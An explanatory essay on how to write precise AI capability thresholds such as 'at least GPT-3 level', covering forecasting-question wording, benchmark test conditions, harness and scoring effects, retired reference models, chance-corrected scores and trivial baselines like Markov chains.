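# How to define an AI capability threshold such as "at least GPT-3 level"

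## What a capability threshold has to do

A capability threshold is the level of performance at which an AI system counts as having some stated ability. Forecasters need one when they bet on the arrival of a certain kind of AI, researchers when they claim that a small model matches a large one, and AI developers when they promise extra safeguards for models that can do dangerous things. A capability criterion is the written rule that sets the threshold and determines which systems pass. "At least GPT-3 level" is a very short criterion, and it is harder to apply than it looks. It compares one system, the candidate, with another, the reference system, whose performance supplies the threshold.

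### Forecasting questions, benchmarks and safety rules

A forecasting question describes a possible future event in terms that someone can later check. On Metaculus, a platform where thousands of people submit probabilities and are scored on accuracy, each question has resolution criteria that state what must happen for the answer to be yes. Deciding the answer is called resolving the question. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* includes a sample question about SpaceX's Starship rocket, which would resolve yes if Starship left the launchpad "intact and under its own power" before midnight on 30 April 2023. The question opened on 17 April and resolved yes on 20 April. Without the quoted words, an explosion that threw the rocket off the pad might have counted as a liftoff.

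Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract, and its administrators follow the text wherever they can. When they can't, they resolve the question as ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened. They annul it if the facts are clear but the wording doesn't cover them. FutureSearch, a company that builds systems for writing and resolving such questions, estimates that Metaculus annuls roughly 8% of its questions. Questions about AI capability are probably more likely to be annulled than resolved as ambiguous, because test scores are often public but people argue about whether they satisfy the wording.

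Most of those scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as trivia questions scored by the percentage answered correctly. Running a benchmark is a form of evaluation. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) defines evaluation as assessing an AI system's output in a specific context and under specific constraints, usually for a specific purpose. The constraints are part of the test conditions, which include everything besides the system that affects the score, such as the prompt, the tools and the number of attempts.

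Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also use capability thresholds in their safety frameworks to trigger stronger security and deployment controls, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, by Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), collects the wording of AI companies' thresholds for cyberattacks. OpenAI's "High" level starts where a model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. The critical level set by Magic, a smaller AI developer, covers a model that cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding new vulnerabilities, or of breaking critical infrastructure, by a factor of at least ten. Both thresholds are comparisons, like "GPT-3 level", but they compare what attackers can do with the model to what they can do without it. Jackson and colleagues found that current approaches are fragmented and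 that many of the thresholds are only weakly connected to empirical evidence.

### "At least GPT-3 level", word by word

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that learns from a large body of text to predict how a text continues. OpenAI presented it in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). It had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which was ten times more than any earlier language model of the same general design. It was notable because it could take on a new task from an instruction or from worked examples in the prompt, typically 10 to 100 of them, with no change to its parameters. Earlier systems usually needed further training on thousands of labelled examples for each task.

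GPT-3 is a weak system by the standards of 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models began in 2025 to complete cyber tasks that typically require ten or more years of human experience. GPT-3 is still useful as a fixed, well-documented reference point, mostly for asking whether someone can reach the same level with far less money or with a different kind of program. Anyone who writes such a question still has to define each word of "at least GPT-3 level".

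"GPT-3" refers to a family of models that differ a great deal in what they can do. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and included "GPT-3" in the name of each, using "GPT-3" alone for the largest. OpenAI later released further variants.

GPT-3 had no single level of ability, although the word "level" suggests a single scale. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it scored 86.4% when given worked examples, against a previous best of 68.0%. It struggled on the reading-comprehension tests RACE and QuAC, so matching it there is much easier. Benchmarks also missed some of what it could do. Gwern, an independent writer who published large collections of GPT-3's creative writing, argued that the GPT-3 paper and its benchmark graphs give a poor sense of the range of things the model could do. A level can also refer to people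 instead of test scores. AISI, for example, uses "apprentice-level" for cyber tasks that require less than a year of experience. A criterion built on benchmark scores captures only part of what people meant by "GPT-3 level", but it is the part that people can check independently.

"At least" leaves open how close a score has to be. GPT-3's best score on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, was 71.2%. A candidate with 71.0% fails on a strict reading, though most people would call that a tie. For it to pass, the definition has to state a margin, the largest shortfall that still counts as "at least as good". The score to match also depends on the test conditions. GPT-3 scored 64.3% on TriviaQA with no worked examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. On WebQuestions, another question-answering test, its scores ranged from 14.4% to 41.5%. A candidate that scores 30% on WebQuestions has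 about double GPT-3's lowest score but falls well short of its highest.

The looser phrase "equivalent on some benchmarks" has further gaps. Read literally, "equivalent" excludes a system that does far better than GPT-3, which few authors want. "Some" could mean two benchmarks out of dozens, and someone with a stake in the answer could choose those two after seeing the results. Averaging over many benchmarks does not solve the problem by itself. Brown and colleagues plotted GPT-3's average over 42 benchmarks and warned readers not to treat it as a "rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself". "Most" has a similar problem, because readers cannot tell from the title of Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), which is due to resolve in January 2027, which benchmarks make up the total.

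### Two kinds of error

A capability criterion can fail in two ways. It can admit a trivial system, meaning a program that meets the wording but lacks the capability the criterion's author had in mind, or it can reject a system that plainly has that capability.

If the criterion is "scores at least as high as GPT-3 on a benchmark in the GPT-3 paper", a pocket calculator with a few lines of code to read the questions would pass, because one of the tasks in that paper was three-digit arithmetic. Changing "a benchmark" to "every benchmark" excludes the calculator, but it also excludes a model that beats GPT-3 on every test except one, where it trails by half a point, and any model that nobody has run on the full set. A market on Manifold, a site where users bet on questions that other users write, ran into this difficulty. The market, called *Will it cost less than 100k USD to train and run*,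 was about whether a model that beat the largest GPT-3 on every benchmark in its paper would cost that little by the end of 2024. A commenter thought the answer was very likely yes but could not name a model that qualified.

A threshold can also exclude the calculator by requiring a single system to take all the tests from text prompts alone. This does not make the threshold more difficult for a real language model to meet. But it is harder to exclude other trivial systems this way, such as Markov chains, which predict the next word from the few words before it, and tree-search programs, which try out many possible answers and keep the best.

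Forecasting platforms handle the same tension differently. A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, wrote that it is not uncommon for Metaculus questions to resolve against the fairly clear answer because of a technicality, while the average Manifold market is far too loose. The commenter added that if Manifold required Metaculus's precision, many people would not bother to ask questions there.

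How much each error matters depends on the use. In a bet, either error costs somebody money. In a safety rule, the two errors have unequal consequences. If the criterion misses a dangerous model, the developer may release it without safeguards. If it includes a harmless one, the developer accepts unnecessary restrictions, and, as Gekker and colleagues point out, repeated false alarms may weaken trust in the evaluation, so that people are less likely to heed it when a real risk emerges. If the possible harm is severe enough, it makes sense to accept many false alarms.

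### Six ways a question goes wrong

Jacob Lagerros and Ben Goldhaber wrote many AI forecasting questions. Their guide, *How to write good AI forecasting questions + Question Database*, sorts the ways such questions fail into six types. Parallel's *Best practices for question writing* is a shorter version with nearly the same examples.

Criteria are ambiguous when they use terms with several meanings. The guide's examples are "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and "hardcoded knowledge", and "level" is ambiguous too. Criteria are underspecified when they do not cover some possible outcome, even if every term is clear. In the guide's example, a question resolves yes if a reputable journal article finds commercial speech recognition more accurate than human listeners. If an article finds that the software is more accurate in some domains but less accurate in most others, the criteria do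 not determine how the question resolves. A GPT-3 threshold would have the same gap if it did not specify how to classify a candidate that beats GPT-3 on half the tests and loses on the rest.

A spurious resolution meets the literal wording of a question but not its intent. The guide's example is the question of whether a government will have nationalised an AI lab by 2024. If the US government took over Ford to rescue car manufacturing, the answer would technically be yes, because Ford has a division for self-driving research. This is the failure that most threatens "at least GPT-3 level", because a trivial system could meet the wording.

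A question has "trivial pathways" when its outcome depends on a cause unrelated to the thing of interest. Lagerros and Goldhaber give the example of asking when a program will play the video game Angry Birds at a superhuman level with no hardcoded knowledge. Few people enter the yearly competition, so the date depends mainly on whether anyone with money and skill decides to try, and is weak evidence of how hard the game is. Criteria that name old benchmarks can have the same problem. The Manifold market's criteria, in a copy from November 2024, required the winning model to have been run on the tests in the GPT-3 paper, except those that had become unavailable or very hard to access. The outcome therefore depended partly on whether anyone would run the required tests.

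Failed parameter tuning means choosing a number that makes the question uninteresting. The date when machines could do 100% of jobs at close to a median employee's performance may be very different from the date for 99.999%, because a few odd jobs (the guide suggests underwater basket weaving) could be hard to automate for uninteresting reasons. A threshold of "all benchmarks" carries the same risk, since a single strange test can decide the outcome.

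The sixth mode, non-incentive-compatible questions, covers cases where forecasters score best by giving an answer they do not believe. For example, a forecaster asked whether the world will end in 2024 scores best by entering the lowest probability the platform allows, because no one would be alive to be rewarded for a higher one. This problem comes more from the rewards than from the definition of the event, and it will rarely affect a question about matching GPT-3.

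### Three properties of a usable threshold

Gekker and colleagues, writing about safety evaluations, say a capability threshold should have three properties. It should be reasonably convenient to measure. If the threshold is "high-school level", for example, at least an expert should be able to tell what that means for the skill in question. It should correspond strongly to the threat, so that there is reason to think a model above the threshold makes the harm more likely. And it should be reasonably easy to resolve, meaning that experts who look at the same results agree on whether the model has crossed it.

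Their worked example concerns software developers without security training who work inside critical infrastructure and might use an AI system to attack it. They set the threshold at the ability to generate code that spreads through the internal network and causes damage in 10% of attempts. An evaluator can count successes, the success rate relates to the feared attack, and two evaluators with the same log should reach the same verdict.

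A threshold can have two of these properties and lack the third. The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk in general-purpose models whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (elementary calculations). That is fairly convenient to measure and easy to resolve, but computing power is only a proxy for what a model can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) raised a correspondence problem with OpenAI's capability thresholds. It marked the company down partly because the thresholds had no explicit link to OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

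A forecasting question may not involve a threat. In that case, the threshold should correspond to the reason for asking the question. Someone who wants to know whether small companies can afford a useful language model needs a different threshold from someone who wants to know whether a new type of program can learn from examples in a prompt, even if both write "GPT-3 level".

Gekker and colleagues give the most weight to ease of resolution. They want the experts to raise their disagreements while designing the threshold, before any results are in.

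### The order of the decisions

Gekker and colleagues start with the decision that the evaluation will inform, rather than with benchmark scores, which tempt authors because they are easy to find. They then work through the threats and the capabilities those threats require, and set the threshold last. The following steps adapt this order to a criterion such as "at least GPT-3 level".

1. Purpose: who will act on the answer, and which of the two errors would cost them more.
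2. Capability: what a system must be able to do, in plain words and without naming a test.
3. Reference system and test conditions: which GPT-3, under which prompts, with how many worked examples.
4. Trivial systems: the simplest programs that could pass, and the rules that keep them out.
5. Benchmarks: which tests give evidence of the capability and still separate real systems from trivial ones.
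6. Combination and margin: how many tests the candidate must pass, and how far below GPT-3 it may fall on each.
7. Resolution: who decides, by what date, on what evidence, and what happens if a test was never run.

An author will often have to go back, for instance when no available benchmark excludes a program from step 4. In its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, Metaculus credits the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock with a check for the finished text. The author asks whether a clairvoyant who looked into the future could say definitively whether the criteria were met.

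## Fixing the reference system and the test conditions

### Equivalent in what?

"GPT-3 equivalent" can describe what a model can do or what it took to build it. Manifold's *Will $10,000 worth of AI hardware be able to train a GPT-3* is a market on whether that much hardware could train a "GPT-3 equivalent model" in under an hour by the end of 2027. It stood at 16% in a copy from 13 September 2025. The market's description defines equivalence by the floating-point operations that GPT-3's training needed, along with space and energy requirements. It rules out algorithmic improvements that make a smaller model just as good, although someone who reads only the title would probably picture such a model.

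The two meanings can give opposite answers. If a researcher trained a model with 7 billion parameters to GPT-3's level in fifty minutes on $10,000 of hardware, it would clearly count if equivalence means capability, but it would not meet the Manifold market's definition. A model with 175 billion parameters trained on scrambled text, using as many operations as GPT-3, would meet that definition even though it would be useless.

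Both meanings are valid. Equivalence in computation tracks only the price and speed of chips, which is what the market's author seems to have wanted. Equivalence in capability also tracks improvements in training methods, and it is the meaning that matters to people who want to use the model. The earlier Manifold market on training a GPT-3-beating model for under $100,000 used this second meaning. An author who wants it should say "performs at least as well as" instead of "equivalent".

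The Manifold text also leaves a gap in how it defines equivalent computation, although computation seems easier to define than capability. It lists energy among the things that make a model equivalent, but newer chips do the same computation with less energy, so a strict reader could argue that an efficient training run is not equivalent.

Newer reference systems pose a bigger obstacle, because developers often keep the amount of training computation secret. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public evidence on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Of the 27 closed systems, whose developers do not let others download them, 19 had no public estimate of training computation, including every closed system from 2026. Only seven of the 62 systems had both a public estimate of training computation and a time horizon from the organisation METR. A time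 horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system can complete half the time. Seven systems are too few to translate a threshold in computation into a threshold in capability with any confidence.

### Which GPT-3?

Brown and colleagues trained eight GPT-3 models, with 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. Their names can mislead someone looking up a score quickly. "GPT-3 Large" is the 760-million-parameter model, the third smallest. The 175-billion-parameter model, which people usually mean by "GPT-3", is about 230 times larger.

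Brown and colleagues found that performance on most tasks rose fairly smoothly with model size. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* reports how four sizes of LLaMA, a later model family from Meta, scored on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects with four options per question. Under the exam's original scoring code, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 35.1%, the 13-billion 47.0%, the 30-billion 58.4% and the 65-billion 63.6%. "At least LLaMA level" would therefore leave a range of 28.5 points on this test alone, and "GPT-3" covers a much wider range of sizes than "LLaMA" does.

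OpenAI also sold GPT-3 models under other names. Its list of retired models, *Deprecations*, includes four base models called ada, babbage, curie and davinci, which were trained only to continue text. It also includes InstructGPT models, such as text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained further to follow instructions. The difference matters for testing because a base model given only a question may continue with more questions, while an instruction-tuned model will usually try to answer. The list doesn't give parameter counts, so the name "davinci" alone doesn't tie the criterion to a row of results in the 2020 paper.

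GPT-3.5 makes it even less clear which models count as GPT-3. OpenAI's July 2023 retirement notice covers "older GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models" and lists them in the same tables without marking which is which. People could disagree in good faith about whether text-davinci-003 is a GPT-3 model.

Later names such as "gpt-3.5-turbo" have a different problem, because they are aliases, labels that point to a dated version of a model and can later point to another. OpenAI released versions under the "gpt-3.5-turbo" label in March, June and November 2023 and in January 2024. Even OpenAI has mixed up the two kinds of name. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user pointed out that the company's shutdown email of April 2026 listed the alias gpt-4-turbo but not the dated version behind it, so developers had to guess whether that version would also be shut down. A criterion should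 name the dated version, because an alias may point to a different system by the time anyone checks the result.

### When nobody can run the reference system

OpenAI shut down the four original base models and the InstructGPT models on 4 January 2024. It offered babbage-002 and davinci-002 as replacements for the base models. It later scheduled both replacements for shutdown on 28 September 2026, together with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The last dated version of GPT-3.5, gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, was due to follow on 23 October.

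OpenAI appears to have kept to that schedule. After the shutdown date, *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) reported that OpenAI had switched off the old GPT-4 and o1 versions in the October batch. By 18 November, OpenAI no longer listed any GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 model among its upcoming shutdowns. Developers can probably no longer run any version of either through its standard service. OpenAI offers some developers dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, but an author can't count on getting it.

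Evaluators can't get new scores from a retired reference system, so even a good benchmark is useless for the comparison if nobody tested GPT-3 on it in time. They also can't check doubtful old scores, and they may be tempted to use a substitute. OpenAI recommended davinci-002 as the replacement for both curie and davinci, although it had charged ten times as much for davinci as for curie. If those two differed in ability, as seems likely from their prices, davinci-002 cannot have been equal to both. An evaluator who runs the substitute is measuring the candidate against a threshold that the criterion's author did not choose.

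OpenAI is unlikely to silently swap a retired reference model for another. According to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), OpenAI does not reroute requests for a retired model, so old test code gets an error message instead of another model's answers.

Newer reference systems will quickly become unavailable too. OpenAI set 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-5, sixteen months after the date of the version it is retiring. The company promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or legal reasons require less. An author who uses a closed model as the reference system should run it on every reference benchmark when writing the criterion, and save the prompts, answers and scores. Picking a model whose weights (trained parameters) anyone can download is safer still. To track progress over time, Costa similarly recommends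 a fixed panel of open-weight models that evaluators retest whenever a benchmark changes.

### How much the conditions move a score

GPT-3's score on CoQA, a test with a series of questions about a passage, rose with the number of worked examples in the prompt, as it did on TriviaQA. Brown and colleagues used F1 scores, which measure how far the words of an answer overlap with those of a correct one. GPT-3 scored 81.5 with only an instruction (zero-shot), 84.0 with one worked example (one-shot) and 85.0 with as many as would fit (few-shot). This spread of 3.5 points is about half the spread on TriviaQA.

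The criterion should state how many examples a few-shot test includes, because the number that fits depends on how much text a model can take in at once. GPT-3's limit was 2,048 tokens. TecAdmin gives the limit of OpenAI's current models as 1.05 million tokens, roughly 500 times as much. If the rule is "as many as fit", the candidate could get thousands of examples where GPT-3 got a few dozen.

The choice between zero-shot and few-shot testing can also favour either the candidate or GPT-3. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" reports that the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores often grew with model size. A small candidate that resembles GPT-3's smaller siblings would therefore score closer to GPT-3 without worked examples than with them.

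The code that turns a model's output into a score can matter more than the examples. In 2023 users noticed that LLaMA's MMLU scores were far lower on a public leaderboard than in the LLaMA paper. Hugging Face, the company that ran the leaderboard and hosts AI models and data, ran the exam with three sets of code. All three used the same questions and five worked examples, and their prompts differed only in details of wording, such as the word "Choices" before the options.

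The larger difference was in what counted as an answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The original code took whichever of the letters A, B, C and D had the highest probability as the model's answer. HELM, a testing suite from Stanford, took the most probable token overall and marked the model wrong if that token was not the correct letter. So a model that gave the word "Zygote" a higher probability than any letter could still score a point under the original code, but not under HELM. The third, the evaluation harness of the research group EleutherAI, compared the probabilities of the complete answers, letter and text together.

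| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA-65B scored 15 points lower with the third program, GPT-NeoX-20B scored seven points higher, and the ranking changed. Under the criterion "at least as good as Falcon-40B on MMLU", LLaMA-65B would pass comfortably with two of the programs and fail with the third. Comparing LLaMA's 48.8% from one program with Falcon's 55.8% from another would be meaningless, even though both are "MMLU scores".

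EleutherAI has since changed its code to match the original, and Hugging Face switched its leaderboard to the new version. But Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) still found that MMLU scores from different sources were hard to compare, so it ran the test again with standard prompts and published every raw answer.

Prompt wording seems to matter less for recent models on simple tests. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes a trial of gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Different prompts and settings gave average scores between 74% and 80%, but the test has only 198 questions and the differences were not statistically significant. The harness or scaffold, the software around a model that manages its memory and gives it tools, now matters more. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing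 software, Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight Chinese model.

The most extreme case so far is from September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games that come without instructions, and it scores systems on how few actions they need compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and published both sets of results the day the model launched. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost at each level of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

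| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (to nearest $100) | Cost, Provider Adapter (to nearest $100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

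With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down from one step to the next. The Provider Adapter uses two features that OpenAI built for its own models. One preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and the other condenses a long history instead of losing parts of it. With these features and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher than it did with the Standard harness at maximum effort. On the same day, Astra would have met a criterion of "at least 80% on ARC-AGI-3" under some test conditions and failed it under others.

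Many people then compared scores across the two harnesses. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, from the technology news site TNW, describes how Astra's 99.9% circulated next to the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. Here the mistake only exaggerated the improvement, but near a threshold it could easily have changed whether a model met it.

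### Choosing the conditions

GPT-3 can no longer be rerun, so evaluators have to rely on its published scores. Anyone can look these up without running a test. Brown and colleagues also printed the exact wording of their prompts, so an evaluator can give a candidate the same ones. Epoch AI found that developers' own scores on GPQA-Diamond agreed with independent runs, which suggests that published scores are usable when the test is simple.

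Published scores can change. TNW reports that *Fortune* compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found five altered figures. Astra's hallucination rate, for example, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. A criterion that relies on a published score should include the number itself and the date.

A fresh run of both systems gives the evaluator control over all of this, but it costs money and introduces new errors. Epoch AI ran several open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond through different companies' servers, and each model's score varied with the server. Some servers refused requests when they were busy, and others cut answers short. In one case the reasoning setting never reached the model, so it performed the same at all three levels. Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and then counted the question as wrong. The *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* of Artificial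 Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, allows up to 30 retries, after which a person reviews what still fails. An author who wants a fresh run should say which of these retry rules applies. It also helps to run the test code first on a model with a known score and check that the result matches.

It is harder to decide whether to test both systems under identical conditions or each under the conditions that suit it best. Artificial Analysis promises identical conditions, with the same prompts, no worked examples and no second attempts. But it sets a different temperature (the amount of randomness in a model's choice of words) for reasoning models than for others, and lets reasoning models write longer answers, because identical settings would severely hurt one group's performance. ARC Prize defends its Standard harness as the fair way to compare models from different companies.

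OpenAI argued the opposite before Astra came out. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once the harness stopped discarding the model's reasoning and condensed old messages instead of deleting them. OpenAI's products use both settings, so the higher score is closer to what customers get. That is a good argument about the product, but OpenAI benefits from the higher score, and Epoch AI warns that a harness made for one model can end up tuned to the test.

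Epoch AI advises using a standard scaffold to compare models and the best available product to find out how far the technology has come. Identical conditions would be unfair for "at least GPT-3 level", even though it looks like a comparison, because GPT-3 needed worked examples to get its best results, while today's chat models do well with only an instruction. Testing both without examples would lower the threshold by seven points on TriviaQA for reasons unrelated to the candidate. It seems better to set the threshold at GPT-3's few-shot score and let the candidate use up to the same number of examples, with a prompt that its tester fixes before seeing the test questions.

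Whether to allow tools is easier to decide, because it usually depends on the purpose of the criterion. GPT-3 answered TriviaQA from memory, so letting a candidate look up the answers with web search would test something else. But if the criterion is about what a complete product can do, banning tools would exclude part of what customers pay for. ARC Prize also let Astra write and run its own code in a third harness, where it built maps, planners and search programs for individual games. The foundation treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and points out that its human testers had no such help.

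Without a cap on attempts, a weak system can pass by trying each task many times. A system that solves each task with a probability of 30% will score about 30% if only the first attempt counts. If it gets ten independent attempts at each task and the best one counts, its expected score is 1 − 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 97%. Brown and colleagues' scores do not count the best of several attempts, so the candidate's shouldn't either.

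A cost cap is useful when the question is about affordable systems, but it can interact with the other test conditions. In the Astra results, a $20,000 cap would exclude every run with the Standard harness and include four with the Provider Adapter. An author who set that cap only to keep spending reasonable would unintentionally rule out the Standard harness.

### When the benchmark itself changes

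A criterion may not be resolved for years, and benchmarks rarely stay the same for that long. Artificial Analysis released version 4.2 of its index of model intelligence in September 2026 and was already using version 5.0.1 in November. Costa's audit treats a score as depending on the model, the benchmark and its version, the prompting method, the computing budget, the judge and the date. A change in any of the others can move the score while the model stays the same.

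Costa does not estimate how often this ruins a comparison, and the audit is a preprint by a single author with a hand-picked sample. It gives two worked cases. In the first, METR replaced version 1.0 of its time-horizon test with version 1.1, and seven systems had results on both. If the new version had multiplied every time horizon by the same factor, a plot of new against old on logarithmic scales would have had a slope of 1. The slope was 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. At that slope, a horizon eight times as long as another system's on the old test would be about twelve times as long on the new one. A threshold of "eight times the reference system" would therefore become easier to meet with no change in either system.

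The second case compares MMLU with its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, using the six systems they have in common. The slope was 0.976, close to a uniform shift, on a logit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, but it was 1.312 on the ordinary percentage scale. Subtracting a fixed number of percentage points therefore doesn't convert an MMLU threshold into an MMLU-Pro threshold. Both samples are small, and Costa calculates that detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take roughly 23 to 31 shared systems.

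When a new version of a test comes out, an author can either keep the old version in the criterion, with its questions and scoring code, or require someone to run the reference system again on the new one. GPT-3 can no longer be run, so an author who uses it as the reference system has to keep the old version and should save a copy of it.

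## Keeping out guessing, constant answers and Markov chains

### A coin at GPT-3 level

Each question in WiC, a benchmark of word meanings, shows the same word in two sentences, and the system has to decide whether the word means the same thing in both. GPT-3 got 49.4% of the questions right with 32 worked examples in its prompt. Brown and colleagues describe that as random chance, and none of the other phrasings they tried did well either. Random guessing gets 50% on average, which is slightly better than GPT-3. So if a criterion requires only that a system be "equivalent to GPT-3 on some benchmarks", a developer can choose WiC and will probably meet the criterion with a system that guesses at random.

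The smaller GPT-3 models are even easier to match. In the ANLI tests, a model must decide whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. Every GPT-3 model except the largest scored almost exactly at chance, about 33%, so random guessing matches even the 13-billion-parameter model on these tests.

A chance-corrected score makes this visible by putting guessing at 0 and a perfect result at 1. Suppose a system knows the answers to a fraction k of the questions and guesses the rest, and each guess is right with probability c. Its score s is then k + (1 − k)c. Solving for k gives the chance-corrected score:

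k = (s − c) / (1 − c)

A score of 60% becomes 0.10/0.50 = 0.20 on a two-choice test (c = 0.5) and 0.35/0.75, or about 0.47, on a four-choice test (c = 0.25). Here are four of GPT-3's few-shot scores with the correction applied. RTE is a two-choice test of whether one sentence follows from another, and RACE-h is the high-school part of RACE. In HellaSwag, the system picks the best ending for a story or a set of instructions.

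| Test | Options | GPT-3 | Guessing | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiC | 2 | 49.4% | 50% | −0.01 |
| RTE | 2 | 69.0% | 50% | 0.38 |
| RACE-h | 4 | 46.8% | 25% | 0.29 |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 79.3% | 25% | 0.72 |

GPT-3's raw score is 22 points higher on RTE than on RACE-h, but more than half of that gap disappears after the correction.

The formula assumes that a system either knows an answer or guesses at random. Someone who can rule out two of four options on every question, and guesses between the other two, gets a corrected score of 0.33 without being sure of any answer. That seems acceptable, because ruling out options takes some knowledge. Uneven answer keys cause more trouble. If "yes" is the right answer to 60% of the questions, a program that always prints "yes" scores 60%, and with c = 0.5 its corrected score is 0.20. The author should instead set c to 0.6, the score from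 always giving the most common answer, which researchers call the majority baseline.

Even with chance correction, a coin can pass a criterion that uses WiC, because GPT-3 and the coin both have corrected scores of about 0 on it. Whoever writes the criterion has to leave WiC out.

### What a Markov chain does with text

A Markov chain uses a little of the text, whereas a coin flip uses none. It is a process in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state. In the simplest version for text, a bigram model, the state is the last word. For example, the training text might be "The dog chased the cat. The cat chased the bird." If the full stop counts as a word and capitals don't matter, "the" occurs four times. The next word is "cat" twice, "dog" once and "bird" once, which gives the first row of this table.

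| Last word | Next word and its probability |
|---|---|
| the | cat 1/2, dog 1/4, bird 1/4 |
| cat | chased 1/2, full stop 1/2 |
| dog | chased 1 |
| chased | the 1 |
| bird | full stop 1 |
| full stop | the 1 |

To write text, a program starts with "the" and keeps drawing the next word from the matching row. It may produce "the dog chased the bird", which makes sense and does not occur in the training text. It may also produce "the cat chased the cat chased the cat", because at the second "cat" it chooses the next word from that word alone, without using the earlier verb. An n-gram model works the same way but uses the previous n − 1 words, so a 5-gram model uses four.

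Researchers usually score such models in two ways. One is next-word accuracy, the share of words for which the model's most probable guess is right. Given the first word of "The dog chased the bird.", the bigram model must predict five more words, counting the full stop. It wrongly predicts "cat" after each "the" and gets the other three right, so its accuracy is 60%.

Perplexity is calculated from the probabilities the model gave to the words that came next. Here these are 1/4, 1, 1, 1/4 and 1, and their product is 1/16. The fifth root of 1/16 is 0.574, and the perplexity is the inverse of that, 1.74. On average, the model was about as unsure as someone choosing among 1.74 equally likely words. A lower perplexity is better. GPT-3's perplexity on the Penn Treebank, an old collection of English text, was 20.5, against a previous best of 35.8 for models without training on that collection.

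A single unseen pair of words can make a model's perplexity infinite. The bigram model gives "the bird chased" a probability of zero because "chased" never follows "bird" in its training text. The usual remedy is backoff, in which the model uses a shorter context if the word never follows the longer one in training. Here it would use how often "chased" occurs overall, which is 2 words in 12. The other probabilities then have to shrink a little so that the total stays at 1.

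### How far word counts can go

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes what was then the largest n-gram model, built from 5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text, with no limit on n. For each prediction, the program finds the longest ending of the prompt that occurs in the stored text and counts which tokens follow it. It has no trained parameters and needs no graphics processors.

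Liu and colleagues tested the program's accuracy using 360 billion tokens, after removing documents that overlapped with the test text so that it couldn't copy the rest of the same document. It predicted 47% of the tokens in human-written text correctly, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model. When it found a match of at least 15 tokens, it was right more than 75% of the time. These figures slightly understate its accuracy, because the test counted a prediction as right only if the true token had a probability above one half.

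A program that only counts words can get nearly half of the next tokens right, so a criterion based on next-word accuracy needs a threshold well above that. The program did well on the easy parts of language, such as the later pieces of a long word, common phrases and the second half of a name, but it was not very good at recalling facts.

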